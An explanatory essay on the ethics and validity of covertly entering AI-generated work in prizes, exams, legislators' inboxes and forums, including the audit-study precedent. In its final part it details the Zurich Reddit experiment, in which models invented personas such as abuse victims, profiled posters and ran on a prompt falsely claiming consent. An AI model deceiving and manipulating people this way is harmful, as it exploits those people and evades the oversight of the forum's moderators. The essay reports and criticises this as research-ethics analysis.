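# Secretly entering AI work where people judge it: ethics and validity

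## What a covert entry test is

A covert entry test measures what AI can do by submitting its work to a contest, journal, exam, forum or market without telling the people who judge submissions there which work is the AI's. The test is related to two older methods: the audit study, in which researchers send matched fictitious applications to real employers and compare the replies, and the hoax, in which an author sends a sham paper to a real journal.

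In an imagined case, a research group has a language model write a short story and enters it for an annual prize under the pen name Ruth Ganley. The foundation that runs the prize receives 900 stories. Volunteer readers cut them to a shortlist of twelve, and three novelists choose the winner. The prize is the venue, and the foundation is the organiser because it runs the venue and sets the rules. The volunteers and the novelists are all judges, because the result of the test depends on what each of them decides. The research group is the entrant, and the other 899 writers are rival entrants who do not know they are competing in an experiment. The story reaches the shortlist, which gives the group a result, but it is not yet clear what that result shows.

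Something close to a covert entry test happened in China in 2023. Fu Changyi, who directs the science fiction committee of a writers' association in Jiangsu province, knew that Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University, worked on AI, and invited him to enter the association's contest. According to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024), an AI program produced the story, the illustrations and the pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. Fu didn't tell the judges. Three of the six voted for the story, which was enough for a second prize, and one of the six realised that a machine had written it. Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?*, which relays Chinese press reports, describes Fu as a judge who wanted to see how the others would decide. If he cast one of the six votes, he did so knowing that the story came from an AI program.

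### Three quantities in one verdict

Readers can easily take three different quantities from a result like this: how good the judges think the work is, whether they notice that it is AI-made, and how far they mark it down once they are told. The last is the label effect, the change in a judgement that comes only from learning that AI made the work.

The Jiangsu contest gave a rough measure of quality and detection. The judges disagreed about the story's quality. The novelist Wang Yanzhong thought it was outstanding compared with beginners' work. Suo Hefu, also a novelist, thought it was weak and disjointed but still gave it 72, after giving some human entries 27. One judge in six detected that the story was AI work. The contest didn't measure the label effect, because nobody showed a labelled copy to a second panel or asked the first panel to score the story again.

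Quality and detection can come apart completely. Park (2026), in *Creative Writing and AI*, describes a 2024 student contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that accepted human, AI and mixed entries and hid from the judges which was which. Of the 41 short stories, four were purely machine-made, and all four landed in the middle of the ranking. Before opening the files that documented how each story came about, all three judges felt certain that one oddly phrased story owed a lot to AI. A student had written it without any. A smoother story that Park quotes beside it was entirely machine-generated. So the judges had a workable sense of which stories they liked and a poor sense of where they came from. A tester who reported only that the AI stories "passed" would hide the difference. (Four stories and three judges are also very few.)

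Researchers have measured the label effect in more than one way. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants compared the same pairs of human and AI stories with either no authorship labels, correct labels, or deliberately wrong labels. Because the stories were the same, any difference between the groups comes from the labels. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rated a text, learned that AI had generated or edited a stated percentage of it, and answered the same questions again. This design removes differences between readers, but it also prompts people to revise an answer they have just given, which few judges in a real venue do.

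The survey in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) measured all three quantities in a sensible order. Participants rated the writing from 1 to 5, then guessed whether AI had produced the stories, and only then learned the answer and described their reaction. Many said their feelings had not changed. Asking about AI makes participants suspect that it was used, so the quality rating has to come first to be free of that suspicion.

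A label effect does not always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), average ratings of short fiction were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were too small to tell apart from chance. A prize that strips names from its entries resembles the unlabelled condition. If judges see the pen name Ruth Ganley, it amounts to a false human label, and the tester is measuring the story plus the label.

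Secrecy does not keep the quantities apart by itself, either. Suppose that judges who suspect nothing would give the story an average score *B*, that a share *s* of the panel suspects AI, and that suspicion shifts a score by *L*, as a label would. The panel's average is then

*B* + *s* × *L*.

As an invented example, if *B* is 70, suspicion lowers a judge's score by 12 points, and one judge in six is suspicious, the average score is 68. Someone who sees only that average can't tell whether the story was slightly weaker or the panel slightly more suspicious. Researchers can easily address this by asking each judge afterwards, before revealing anything, whether any entry seemed AI-made. The calculation also assumes that suspicious judges would otherwise have scored like the rest, but they may be closer readers.

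### Degrees of secrecy

Testers can keep the secret from more people or fewer.

| Degree | Do organisers know of the test? | Do judges know that AI work may be present? | Do judges know which work it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully covert | No | No | No |
| Organisers know, judges do not | Yes | No | No |
| Judges warned but blind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judges recruited and consenting | Yes | Yes, and they have agreed to be research subjects | Not until they have judged |
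| Work openly labelled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Ruth Ganley case is fully covert. The Jiangsu contest belongs one row down in the table because Fu knew about the AI entry. The Santa Barbara contest was warned but blind, and everyone there, including rival entrants, knew the terms before entering.

The difference between warned and recruited judges is one of purpose, and it is smaller than the table suggests. Warned judges come to pick a winner and tolerate the possibility of AI entries, while recruited judges come to take part in a study, often in a venue that exists only for that study. Recruited judges can even agree to be misled. In what *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* calls "authorized deception", people learn before volunteering that some descriptions of the procedure will or may be misleading, and they decide whether to accept that. The last row of the table is not covert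 and is included for comparison. It covers cases such as a French prize that sets out to celebrate machine-made novels. Dancey-Downs criticises that prize in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* for sending the wrong message.

People subject to covert tests make similar distinctions on their own. For *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics*, researchers in Western Australia asked dental staff about studies in which callers pose as patients. One dental assistant would accept such calls if the manager knew and the other staff did not. A dentist thought them ethical if staff knew that calls would come but not from whom. A few respondents did not object to a fully covert approach. This was a pilot survey, and individual remarks cannot show how common each view is.

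### What a favourable judgement means in each venue

Winning a prize means that the judges preferred an entry to its competitors, so "winning a literary prize" can describe very different achievements, depending on who those competitors were. The Jiangsu contest drew nearly 200 entries, mainly from beginners aged 14 to 45, and 90 of them won something. The AI story's second prize put it somewhere in the top 38. According to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), a regional win in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize meant beating 7,806 rivals. The article treated the winning story as allegedly AI-written, but the prize's organiser later rejected that allegation.

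A journal accepts a paper when an editor, usually advised by a few reviewers, thinks it is good enough to print. Acceptance does not show that the paper is better than any particular rival, and a paper that was barely good enough looks the same in print as one the reviewers admired.

Examiners mark exams against a scheme written with human candidates in mind. Park suspects that AI prose earns middling grades largely because rubrics reward what AI does well, such as tidy organisation and standard phrasing. If so, the mark applies the scheme accurately but is a poor guide to what the examiners wanted to measure.

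On a forum, a favourable judgement is a response from a reader, such as an upvote, a reply or perhaps a stated change of mind. Readers choose what to respond to, and most don't respond to anything, so silence could mean that they were bored or that nobody saw the post. In a market, a favourable judgement is a sale. The buyer thought the book was worth its price, often after seeing only the cover, a description and a sample. A sale is therefore good evidence about the listing but weaker evidence about the book, unless the tester also tracks refunds and reviews.

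### Consent, ethics boards and debriefing

Research on people normally begins with informed consent, which means that a person agrees to take part knowing what the research involves. The *Belmont Report*, the classic American statement from 1979, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It allows researchers to withhold some information if withholding it is truly necessary for the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling people afterwards where appropriate. Researchers must still answer direct questions truthfully. This matters for contests because a box for declaring AI use on an entry form is very close to a direct question.

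An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, checks research plans against ethical standards. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection.

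It is not clear whether a prize judge counts as a research subject. The regulation protects a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, and a tester might argue that the information is about the story. Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation*, describes the same gap in studies of institutions. A researcher who wants to know whether a licensing agency favours high-caste applicants needs no data on any individual official, so formal review may not cover the study. The tester's argument is somewhat plausible for the first of the three quantities, but it hardly applies to the other two, because "five of the six judges did not notice" is a fact about judges.

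The federal rule also covers only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that enters its own model's work in a contest at its own expense may never have to submit the test to a review board.

Where the rule does apply, a board may waive consent, which means letting researchers study people without their prior agreement. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f) it must find, and put on record, that the study meets these conditions:

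1. The study exposes its subjects to no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If the study uses private information or biological samples that can identify people, the researchers could not practicably use them in a form that does not.
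4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information after taking part.

For a story prize, most of the argument is likely to be about the second and fourth conditions. Under the Belmont Report, reviewers should distinguish cases where disclosure would destroy the research from cases where it would merely inconvenience the researcher. The Santa Barbara contest ran well with judges who knew that AI entries were coming, so a tester who wants judges with no suspicion has to explain why they could not answer their question with that contest's design. A separate provision exempts some brief and harmless studies of adults from the policy's main requirements, but a study that involves deception qualifies only if the subjects agreed beforehand to be misled, which rules out a fully covert test.

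Debriefing, which means telling people after a study what was done and why, meets the last condition. *Informed consent*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, includes repairing any harm and asking for consent afterward as part of debriefing. Its general rule is "some form of consent for most research", with stronger and weaker forms for different risks. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, quoted in *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, goes further. Psychologists must explain any deception as early as is feasible, at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. This is easy in a laboratory with two hundred volunteers, but on a panel of three, one withdrawal removes a third of the evidence. Withdrawal also doesn't help the writer who missed the shortlist.

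### A test and an entry for gain

Many people enter AI work without saying so because they want the prize, the publication or the money. Judges cannot tell these entries from a fully covert test. In a test, however, the tester has three things before submitting the entry: a question that the judges' decision will help to answer, a record of what is being submitted and how it was made, and a plan to tell the people concerned on a known date, whatever the outcome. The Belmont Report similarly defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and permit conclusions, usually under a written protocol.

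By that standard the Jiangsu entry is a borderline case. Fu had a question and called the exercise "a bit like an experiment". Shen planned to publish the method, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024), which adds that the rules did not ban AI. But the protocol was thin, with one story, six votes and no stated hypothesis. A 2025 case from the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis looks more like ordinary competition, since nothing in Yu's account of it, in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, suggests a question or a plan to disclose. Yu reports that a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' prize, and that its author said generative AI had made a large majority of it. The publisher then cancelled the print edition and the manga adaptation.

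The timing of the record matters because an entrant who is caught can claim that the entry was an experiment all along. A dated protocol, filed with an ethics board or another third party before the deadline, shows that the test was planned. Without one, outsiders cannot tell a test from an entry made for gain that was later discovered. An entry is also not a test in any useful sense if the entrant would have kept quiet about a rejection.

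An accusation of AI use is not a covert entry test either. In 2026, several literary prizes faced claims that winners had used AI. Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation said it was satisfied that no AI went into one disputed story. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing as cleared too, and adds that all the accused writers were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. These disputes reveal something about suspicion of AI use, but they cannot show how AI work fares with judges, because nobody has established that any of the disputed entries was AI work.

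### Four positions

Defenders of secret entry argue that a fully covert test is a legitimate field experiment, because only judges who suspect nothing decide as they ordinarily would. Their firmest opponents argue that nobody may, without consent, make judges research subjects, take up their time or put rival entrants' chances at risk for a study. Others would ask the organiser for permission without telling the judges. Advocates of open testing would recruit judges who agree in advance to assess a mix of human and AI work and learn afterwards which was which.

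## The case for secret entry as a field experiment

The best argument for a fully covert test of AI is precedent. Social scientists have secretly tested employers, landlords and politicians for more than fifty years, and governments have run similar tests. Gaddis and Crabtree (2021), in *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*, trace the method partly to the British Parliament's late-1960s audit of discrimination in employment, housing and services. The US government audited housing for racial discrimination in the late 1970s and again in 1989, 2000 and 2012. A defender of secret entry can argue that submitting work to a prize jury under an invented author's name is no worse than sending a landlord an inquiry from an invented tenant.

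### How an audit study works

Researchers use audits because ordinary data omit some of what employers see about applicants. A survey may show that Black workers earn less than white workers with the same schooling, but differences the survey doesn't record could explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by writing the applications themselves.

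1. They started from real résumés on two job websites, removed the names and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. Then they moved them between cities, so that a Boston job seeker's history became a Chicago applicant's, with Chicago schools and employers.
2. They chose one feature to vary, the applicant's name. Massachusetts birth records showed which first names were distinctively white or Black, and people in public places in Chicago said which race each name suggested to them. Maurice and Jerome failed that check, so the researchers dropped them.
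3. They let chance assign the names. Most job ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, one résumé drew a name like Emily Walsh and the other a name like Lakisha Washington.
4. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads in 2001 and 2002, and counted which applicants got a call or an email about an interview.
5. They compared the two callback rates.

Of the 2,435 résumés with white-sounding names, 9.65% got a callback, compared with 6.45% of the same number with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of work experience. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

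Sending résumés instead of people also fixed a weakness in earlier audits, which sent trained people to interviews. Those people knew what the study was about and could unintentionally do worse in the role they expected to fail. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their own study measured callbacks rather than hiring, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that newspaper ads are only one way to find work.

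For 83% of the ads, no applicant got a callback. A single employer's decision therefore shows almost nothing, and the evidence comes from the average over many employers. The Jiangsu contest was secret, like an audit, but lacked an audit's sample size. Anyone who defends a secret entry on the same grounds as an audit needs a comparably large sample.

### Why auditors do not ask first

British MPs complained that a study had wasted their time and taxpayers' money after they discovered that researchers had sent some of the emails that appeared to come from constituents. Gaddis, Crabtree and nine colleagues replied that people who know they are being studied may adjust their answers to look less prejudiced, and may not know their own biases. Audits avoid both problems because they "record subjects' behaviour without their knowledge".

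Landgrave (2021), in *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?*, found that state legislative offices in the United States discriminated against Hispanics, but less when they believed their behaviour would become public. Landgrave designed the experiment to use as little deception as possible and still detected discrimination, so researchers can sometimes get an answer with much less secrecy than the standard audit uses.

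The defence also needs the harm to be small. Professional codes in sociology and political science, like the federal waiver rules, excuse researchers from seeking consent only on that condition. Gaddis and Crabtree concede that nobody can easily add up all the harms, and ask researchers to consider the setting, the sample size and the outcome they measure. A routine question to an official costs a few minutes. A fictitious job application can push a real applicant out of the callback pool, and a burst of emails about a live policy issue can mislead a politician about what voters want. They also raise a problem that they have not solved: ethics boards do not know what other researchers are sending to the same people at the same time, so no board can see the total burden. (They suggest a central register. Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*,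 would have researchers donate time or money to the communities affected.)

Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, argue that researchers may deceive the people they test because markets are not very truthful anyway, discrimination does social harm, and the method is more accurate and transparent than the alternatives. They object to deceiving the testers, which they consider harmful and unnecessary. Zittel, Louwerse and colleagues (2023), in *Should we conduct correspondence study field experiments with political elites?*, are more cautious. They think covert emails to politicians are worth pursuing because they can improve government, but that the trade-offs are particularly hard.

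### Comparing secrecy with the best alternative

Crabtree and Dhima argue in *Auditing ethics* that anyone who weighs the ethical drawbacks of an audit must also weigh how much researchers could learn about discrimination by other means. This is a more demanding test than comparing a covert study with no study. It can help defend an audit if the alternative is a harmless survey that gives the wrong answer, but it can also count against an audit if a more open design would work nearly as well.

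If *B* stands for the value of what a design teaches and *C* for its costs to everyone involved, a covert test is better than the best open one only when

*B*(covert) − *B*(open) > *C*(covert) − *C*(open).

The benefit of secrecy is only the knowledge it adds beyond what a test without secrecy would provide. For the imagined Ruth Ganley story, the obvious alternative is a contest with warned but blind judges, like the one at Santa Barbara, which already shows how AI stories rank against human ones. Secrecy would also show how that ranking differs from the one unwarned judges would produce. The difference may be large or tiny, depending on how much a warning changes judges' decisions. A defender of secret entry can fairly answer that nobody will know the size of the difference unless somebody runs a few covert tests. That is a good reason to run a few, but it does little to support making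 secrecy the default.

### AI answers in Reading's exams

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues ran the most thorough covert test of AI in an exam system. They submitted answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for exams in five undergraduate psychology modules at the University of Reading in England (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024).

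The university's technical staff created accounts for 33 invented students. These students handed in 63 scripts alongside 1,134 from real students, or about one script in twenty. Everyone sat the exams at home. Three modules asked for four short answers in two and a half hours, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. The researchers pasted each question into a standard GPT-4 prompt for that type of exam. They removed stray reference lists and did minimal formatting on the essays, but made no other edits and discarded no answers. Human judgement therefore shaped these scripts far less than it shaped the Jiangsu story, and they were close to what a lazy student would have got from GPT-4.

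The markers were academic staff and paid doctoral students, who saw anonymous scripts and knew about ChatGPT but not about the study. The university's misconduct rules barred AI from exams, and the markers had guidance on warning signs, such as answers that seemed too good to be true or references that did not fit the claims. Some had put exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with scripts they doubted. The study therefore tested markers with the level of suspicion that was ordinary in 2023, and telling them that AI scripts were coming would have changed how suspicious they were.

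Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. These figures would be more informative alongside the flag rate for real students, because if markers also flagged 6% of those scripts, their flags would not distinguish AI work from student work. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some real students also used AI.

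The AI scripts earned grades that were on average just over half a classification boundary higher than the real students' grades. A full boundary, such as from an upper second to a first, is ten percentage points. To see how consistent this advantage was, the researchers randomly drew as many student scripts as there were AI scripts in a module, compared the two median grades, and repeated this 100,000 times. The AI median was higher nearly every time in four modules, but only 19% of the time in the fifth, a final-year essay module. The paper's overall figure, 83.4%, is close to the unweighted average of the five modules, so the final-year module lowers it a lot despite having only three AI essays.

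The researchers left the four flagged scripts out of their grade plots, which could slightly overstate the AI's performance if those scripts were also weak. If students were using AI too, the study compared GPT-4 with a mix of aided and unaided students.

The approval is as interesting as the result. After reading the full protocol, the lead of the university's ethics committee classed the project as quality assurance, which meant that it needed no research ethics submission. The researchers then got unanimous approval from the pro-vice-chancellor for education, the teaching deans, two committee chairs and their head of school. Nobody asked the markers for consent. The label is hard to square with the Belmont Report's definition of research, given that the team set out to answer a general question and published the answer in a journal. In practice, though, the study treated the markers fairly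 well. The researchers chose only exams where they could bring in paid markers to offset the extra work, and afterwards they invited all the markers to two sessions to explain the study and hear reactions. They report that the markers were very supportive. (The head of school chaired both sessions, which may not have encouraged complaints.)

The Reading study only partly supports the case for full secrecy. The organiser knew about the test, agreed to it and paid for it, so the university was testing itself. In the Reddit experiment, by contrast, outside researchers posted AI comments on a forum without first asking its moderators. Secrecy also mattered more for one of the Reading study's results than for the other. Markers who had agreed to grade a mix of human and AI work, without being told which was which, could have produced similar grades, but they could hardly have shown how often markers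 notice AI when nobody has told them to look for it.

### Machine letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran a larger test in 2020 to find out whether someone could use a language model to fake a wave of public opinion. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they explain that student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then produced new letters modelled on the students' work. According to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, the training examples were twelve student letters, one for each side of each issue, and GPT-3 wrote 100 versions of each.

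A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by humans and some by AI, to about 7,200 state legislators, about five each. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) reports that the researchers first phoned about 30 offices to learn how much mail they received, so that the study's emails would not look like spam. They made up the AI constituents' names from common first names and surnames in government records. University reviewers gave the project an extra review because it involved deception.

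Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters, a statistically significant gap of 1.9 percentage points. The two rates were nearly the same on guns and health. On education, the AI letters got a slightly higher reply rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about four points lower.

Kreps and Kriner treat the reply rate as a measure of how credible each kind of letter was, and they cite earlier audits that had emailed legislators under Hispanic, Black or Muslim names. The measure is rough, because legislators sometimes reply to letters they doubt. One GPT-3 letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father, and the legislator wrote back, puzzled about the name, and asked for a meeting. Silence is just as ambiguous, because more than four in five letters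 went unanswered, whether a person or GPT-3 wrote them. Some legislators said afterwards that they ignored mail without signs of a local connection, and a Cornell student's letter could lack those signs as easily as one by GPT-3.

Accounts of the debriefing conflict. Gothamist reports that the researchers contacted some of the legislators afterwards. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman who is a colleague of the researchers at Cornell, says every legislator received an explanation of the study and the reason for the deception. The difference matters because the defence of covert studies relies on debriefing. The same article prints two sample openings about gun control, one human and one by GPT-3, but its labels are the opposite of those in the researchers' own account. Someone apparently mixed them up, which is slight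 evidence that the letters were hard to tell apart.

The two studies used GPT-3 and the 2023 version of GPT-4, which are several generations behind current models, so their results are weak evidence of how AI work would fare today. The studies are still useful as examples of method.

### Where the analogy with audits breaks down

Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the name on a résumé. Even this did not isolate race perfectly, because a name can also suggest social class. They checked whether callbacks were related to the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation. A covert entry test does not hold everything else constant in this way, because an AI essay differs from a student's essay in vocabulary, structure, errors, choice of examples and much else.

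At Reading, the students and GPT-4 also worked under different conditions. Students chose which questions to answer, while the researchers assigned questions to their invented students by rotation. Students also worked against the clock, whereas GPT-4 needed seconds. The half-boundary advantage reflects all these differences together, so a university cannot tell from it whether markers were rewarding better understanding, smoother prose or the absence of exam-day panic.

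A total difference is still worth knowing. A university that wants to know whether a student could cheat with GPT-4 and get away with it doesn't need a breakdown of causes. But the same result does not by itself show that the model understands psychology better than undergraduates do, or that markers prefer machine prose. The legislator study has a similar limit. Random assignment means that the gap in replies comes from the letters, but the comparison is between one batch of GPT-3 letters and letters by a group of Cornell undergraduates, who would not be a sample of constituents however many emails were sent.

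In AI research, the design that most resembles a résumé audit is a label experiment such as *The human-authorship halo*, which keeps the text fixed and varies only the label. But participants can consent and read the stories in an open study, so this design does not need secret entry.

Part of the moral case for deception also weakens when the method is applied to AI entries. Riach and Rich justify deception partly by the harm that discrimination does, and an employer who discriminates has an obvious motive to hide it. A prize juror who likes a machine-made story has done nothing wrong. Secrecy could still improve the measurement, since the juror might well judge differently after a warning, but it does not expose misconduct. The tester therefore needs a different public-interest reason for it. At Reading that reason was the value of a degree, and in the legislator study it was the risk of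 faked public opinion. A company that wants to announce that its model won a poetry prize has a much weaker justification.

### The problem of unequal spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that callback rates can differ without discrimination, even in audits with perfectly matched applicants. Neumark (2012) explains why with a simple model in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. An employer considers what a résumé shows and what it leaves out, and offers an interview if the expected total clears a bar. Suppose the hidden qualities of two groups have the same average, but vary more in one group. If the résumé is weak, only someone with outstanding hidden qualities can clear the bar, and the more varied group contains more such people. If the résumé is strong, only someone with very poor hidden qualities will miss it, and the more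 varied group contains more of those too. Which group gets more callbacks therefore depends on how good the researchers made the résumés.

In slightly simplified notation, the chance of a callback is

Φ((*x* + *γ* − *c*) / *σ*),

where *x* is the value of what the résumé shows, *c* is the bar, *σ* is the spread of the hidden qualities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term *γ* is the penalty from discrimination, which is zero if there is none and negative if there is some. As an invented example, let *γ* be zero and let the résumé fall one unit short of the bar. If *σ* is 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants, the callback rates are 15.9% and 10.6%. White applicants do 50% better with no discrimination at all. If the résumé is one unit above the bar instead, the rates are 84.1% and 89.4%, and Black applicants do better.

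Neumark also offers a correction. In this model, the effect of a given résumé improvement on the fraction inside Φ depends on *σ*. If employers value the improvement equally in both groups, researchers can calculate the ratio of the two spreads from how strongly each group's callbacks respond to it, and then estimate *γ* properly. This requires résumés of varying quality, which most audits have not used. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, found ten studies with suitable data and applied the correction. The housing results held up. In the labour market studies, just over half of the estimates of discrimination fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The precedent that defenders of secret entry rely on is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests, at least for hiring.

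One part of the objection mostly disappears when AI work is entered for a prize or an exam. Judges see the whole work, and because they don't know which entries are AI-made, they can't use that fact to guess at anything hidden. But the result still depends on where the bar is set. Suppose that human and AI entries both average 60 points and their scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 12 for the human entries and 6 for the AI ones. At a pass mark of 50, about 95% of the AI entries pass and 80% of the human ones. At a prize threshold of 75, fewer than 1% of the AI entries succeed, against 11% of the human ones. Using the same work, one tester could report that AI beats people and another that it cannot compete. The narrower spread assumed for AI is plausible, since Reading's AI grades bunched near the top of the range and Santa Barbara's AI stories bunched in the middle.

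The legislator study is more exposed to this problem because its only outcome was whether an office replied, and offices had to guess from the text whether a real constituent had written. Under the same normal model, if the human and AI letters were equally convincing on average, a spread about 8% narrower among the AI letters would produce the whole gap between 17.3% and 15.4%. That is plausible for letters that all derive from twelve originals. We cannot tell from reply counts alone whether GPT-3 wrote worse letters or just more uniform ones. Reading's markers used a graded scale, so researchers can compare the full range of marks there as well as the share above a line.

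## The case against secret entry without consent

The main objection to secret entry is that nobody asked the judges for their consent, and better statistics cannot fix that. Critics have raised it most forcefully against an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. The case is a fair test of the objection because the researchers had a serious question and had submitted their plan to an ethics committee.

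### The Zurich experiment

The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. A user posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The posters were therefore the judges, and the volunteer moderators, who ban undisclosed AI comments, were the organisers. The researchers told neither group, so the test was fully covert.

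In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers describe a pipeline with six steps:

1. A model screened new posts and skipped any that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. A program assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models that wrote the reply saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of the poster. In the community-aligned condition, the writer was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas.
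3. For the personalised condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The models wrote 16 drafts of a reply.
5. An AI judge compared the drafts in a knockout tournament and picked one.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The researchers told the models not to lie about facts, but let them make up a persona and describe its past experiences. Trott points out in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that the second instruction contradicts the first. The profiling prompt also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

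The models freely invented identities and experiences, as they had been permitted to do. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One comment gave an invented first-person account of being abused at 15 by an older woman.

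The ethics review was weaker than the word "approved" in the researchers' draft suggests. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a faculty committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Such advice is not legally binding in Zurich. The researchers told nobody on the forum until they had finished collecting data, and they broke the forum's rule on AI.

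The moderators say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without going back to the committee. If so, no committee had examined the profiling before it began.

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, explained the study and apologised for breaking the rule. The moderators filed a complaint asking the university to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before experiments. But it said it could not forbid publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

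On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the university's statement that they did so "of their own accord". The draft had already circulated, and the figures below come from it.

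### What the results can support

The AI accounts answered 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded 583 of these (55%) because the posts had since been deleted, leaving 478. The human baseline was 2.7%, the share of ordinary users' direct replies that earned a delta.

| Condition | Reported success rate (95% interval) | Rate if every dropped post was a failure | That rate relative to the human baseline |
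|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.180 (0.13 to 0.25) | 0.081 | 3.0 times |
| Generic | 0.168 (0.12 to 0.23) | 0.076 | 2.8 times |
| Community-aligned | 0.090 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.041 | 1.5 times |

The headline claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from the first column of figures. In that column, profiling the posters, the most intrusive step in the pipeline, gained about one percentage point over not profiling them. That is far less than the margin of error, so the study detected no benefit from profiling.

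The dropped posts are a serious problem because they disappeared after the AI had replied. Random assignment makes the three groups comparable at the start, but they stay comparable only if the deletions are unrelated to the replies. A poster might delete a thread because every reply was useless, or because they lost the argument and felt embarrassed, so the surviving posts could make the AI look better or worse than it was.

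A worst case at least puts a floor under the results. Suppose that no dropped post produced a delta, and that the drops were spread evenly across the three conditions. A reported rate *r* then becomes

*r* × 478 / 1,061 ≈ 0.45*r*,

which gives the third column. The personalised and generic conditions would still be well ahead of the baseline. The community-aligned condition would not be clearly ahead: with about 350 posts in each group, its interval would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.07, which includes the human rate.

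This floor may be too low, since the human baseline may need the same correction. The researchers do not say whether they also removed deleted posts from the human figures. If they did, and the same share of posts had been deleted, the human rate would fall to 0.012 in the worst case and the ratios would return to their original values. The generic condition's rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.2 times the human rate, depending on how the researchers counted deleted human posts.

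A correction of this kind cannot make up for the missing human arm. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply, but none to a human writer. Ordinary users choose which posts to answer, and some write only one line, while the AI's comment was the best of 16 drafts. A fair comparison would have sent a random share of the posts to people with time to write a proper reply. The researchers did compare the AI with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, and the personalised condition ranked in the 99th percentile. This comparison excludes casual users, but it uses the uncorrected 0.18, and the regular users still chose which posts to answer.

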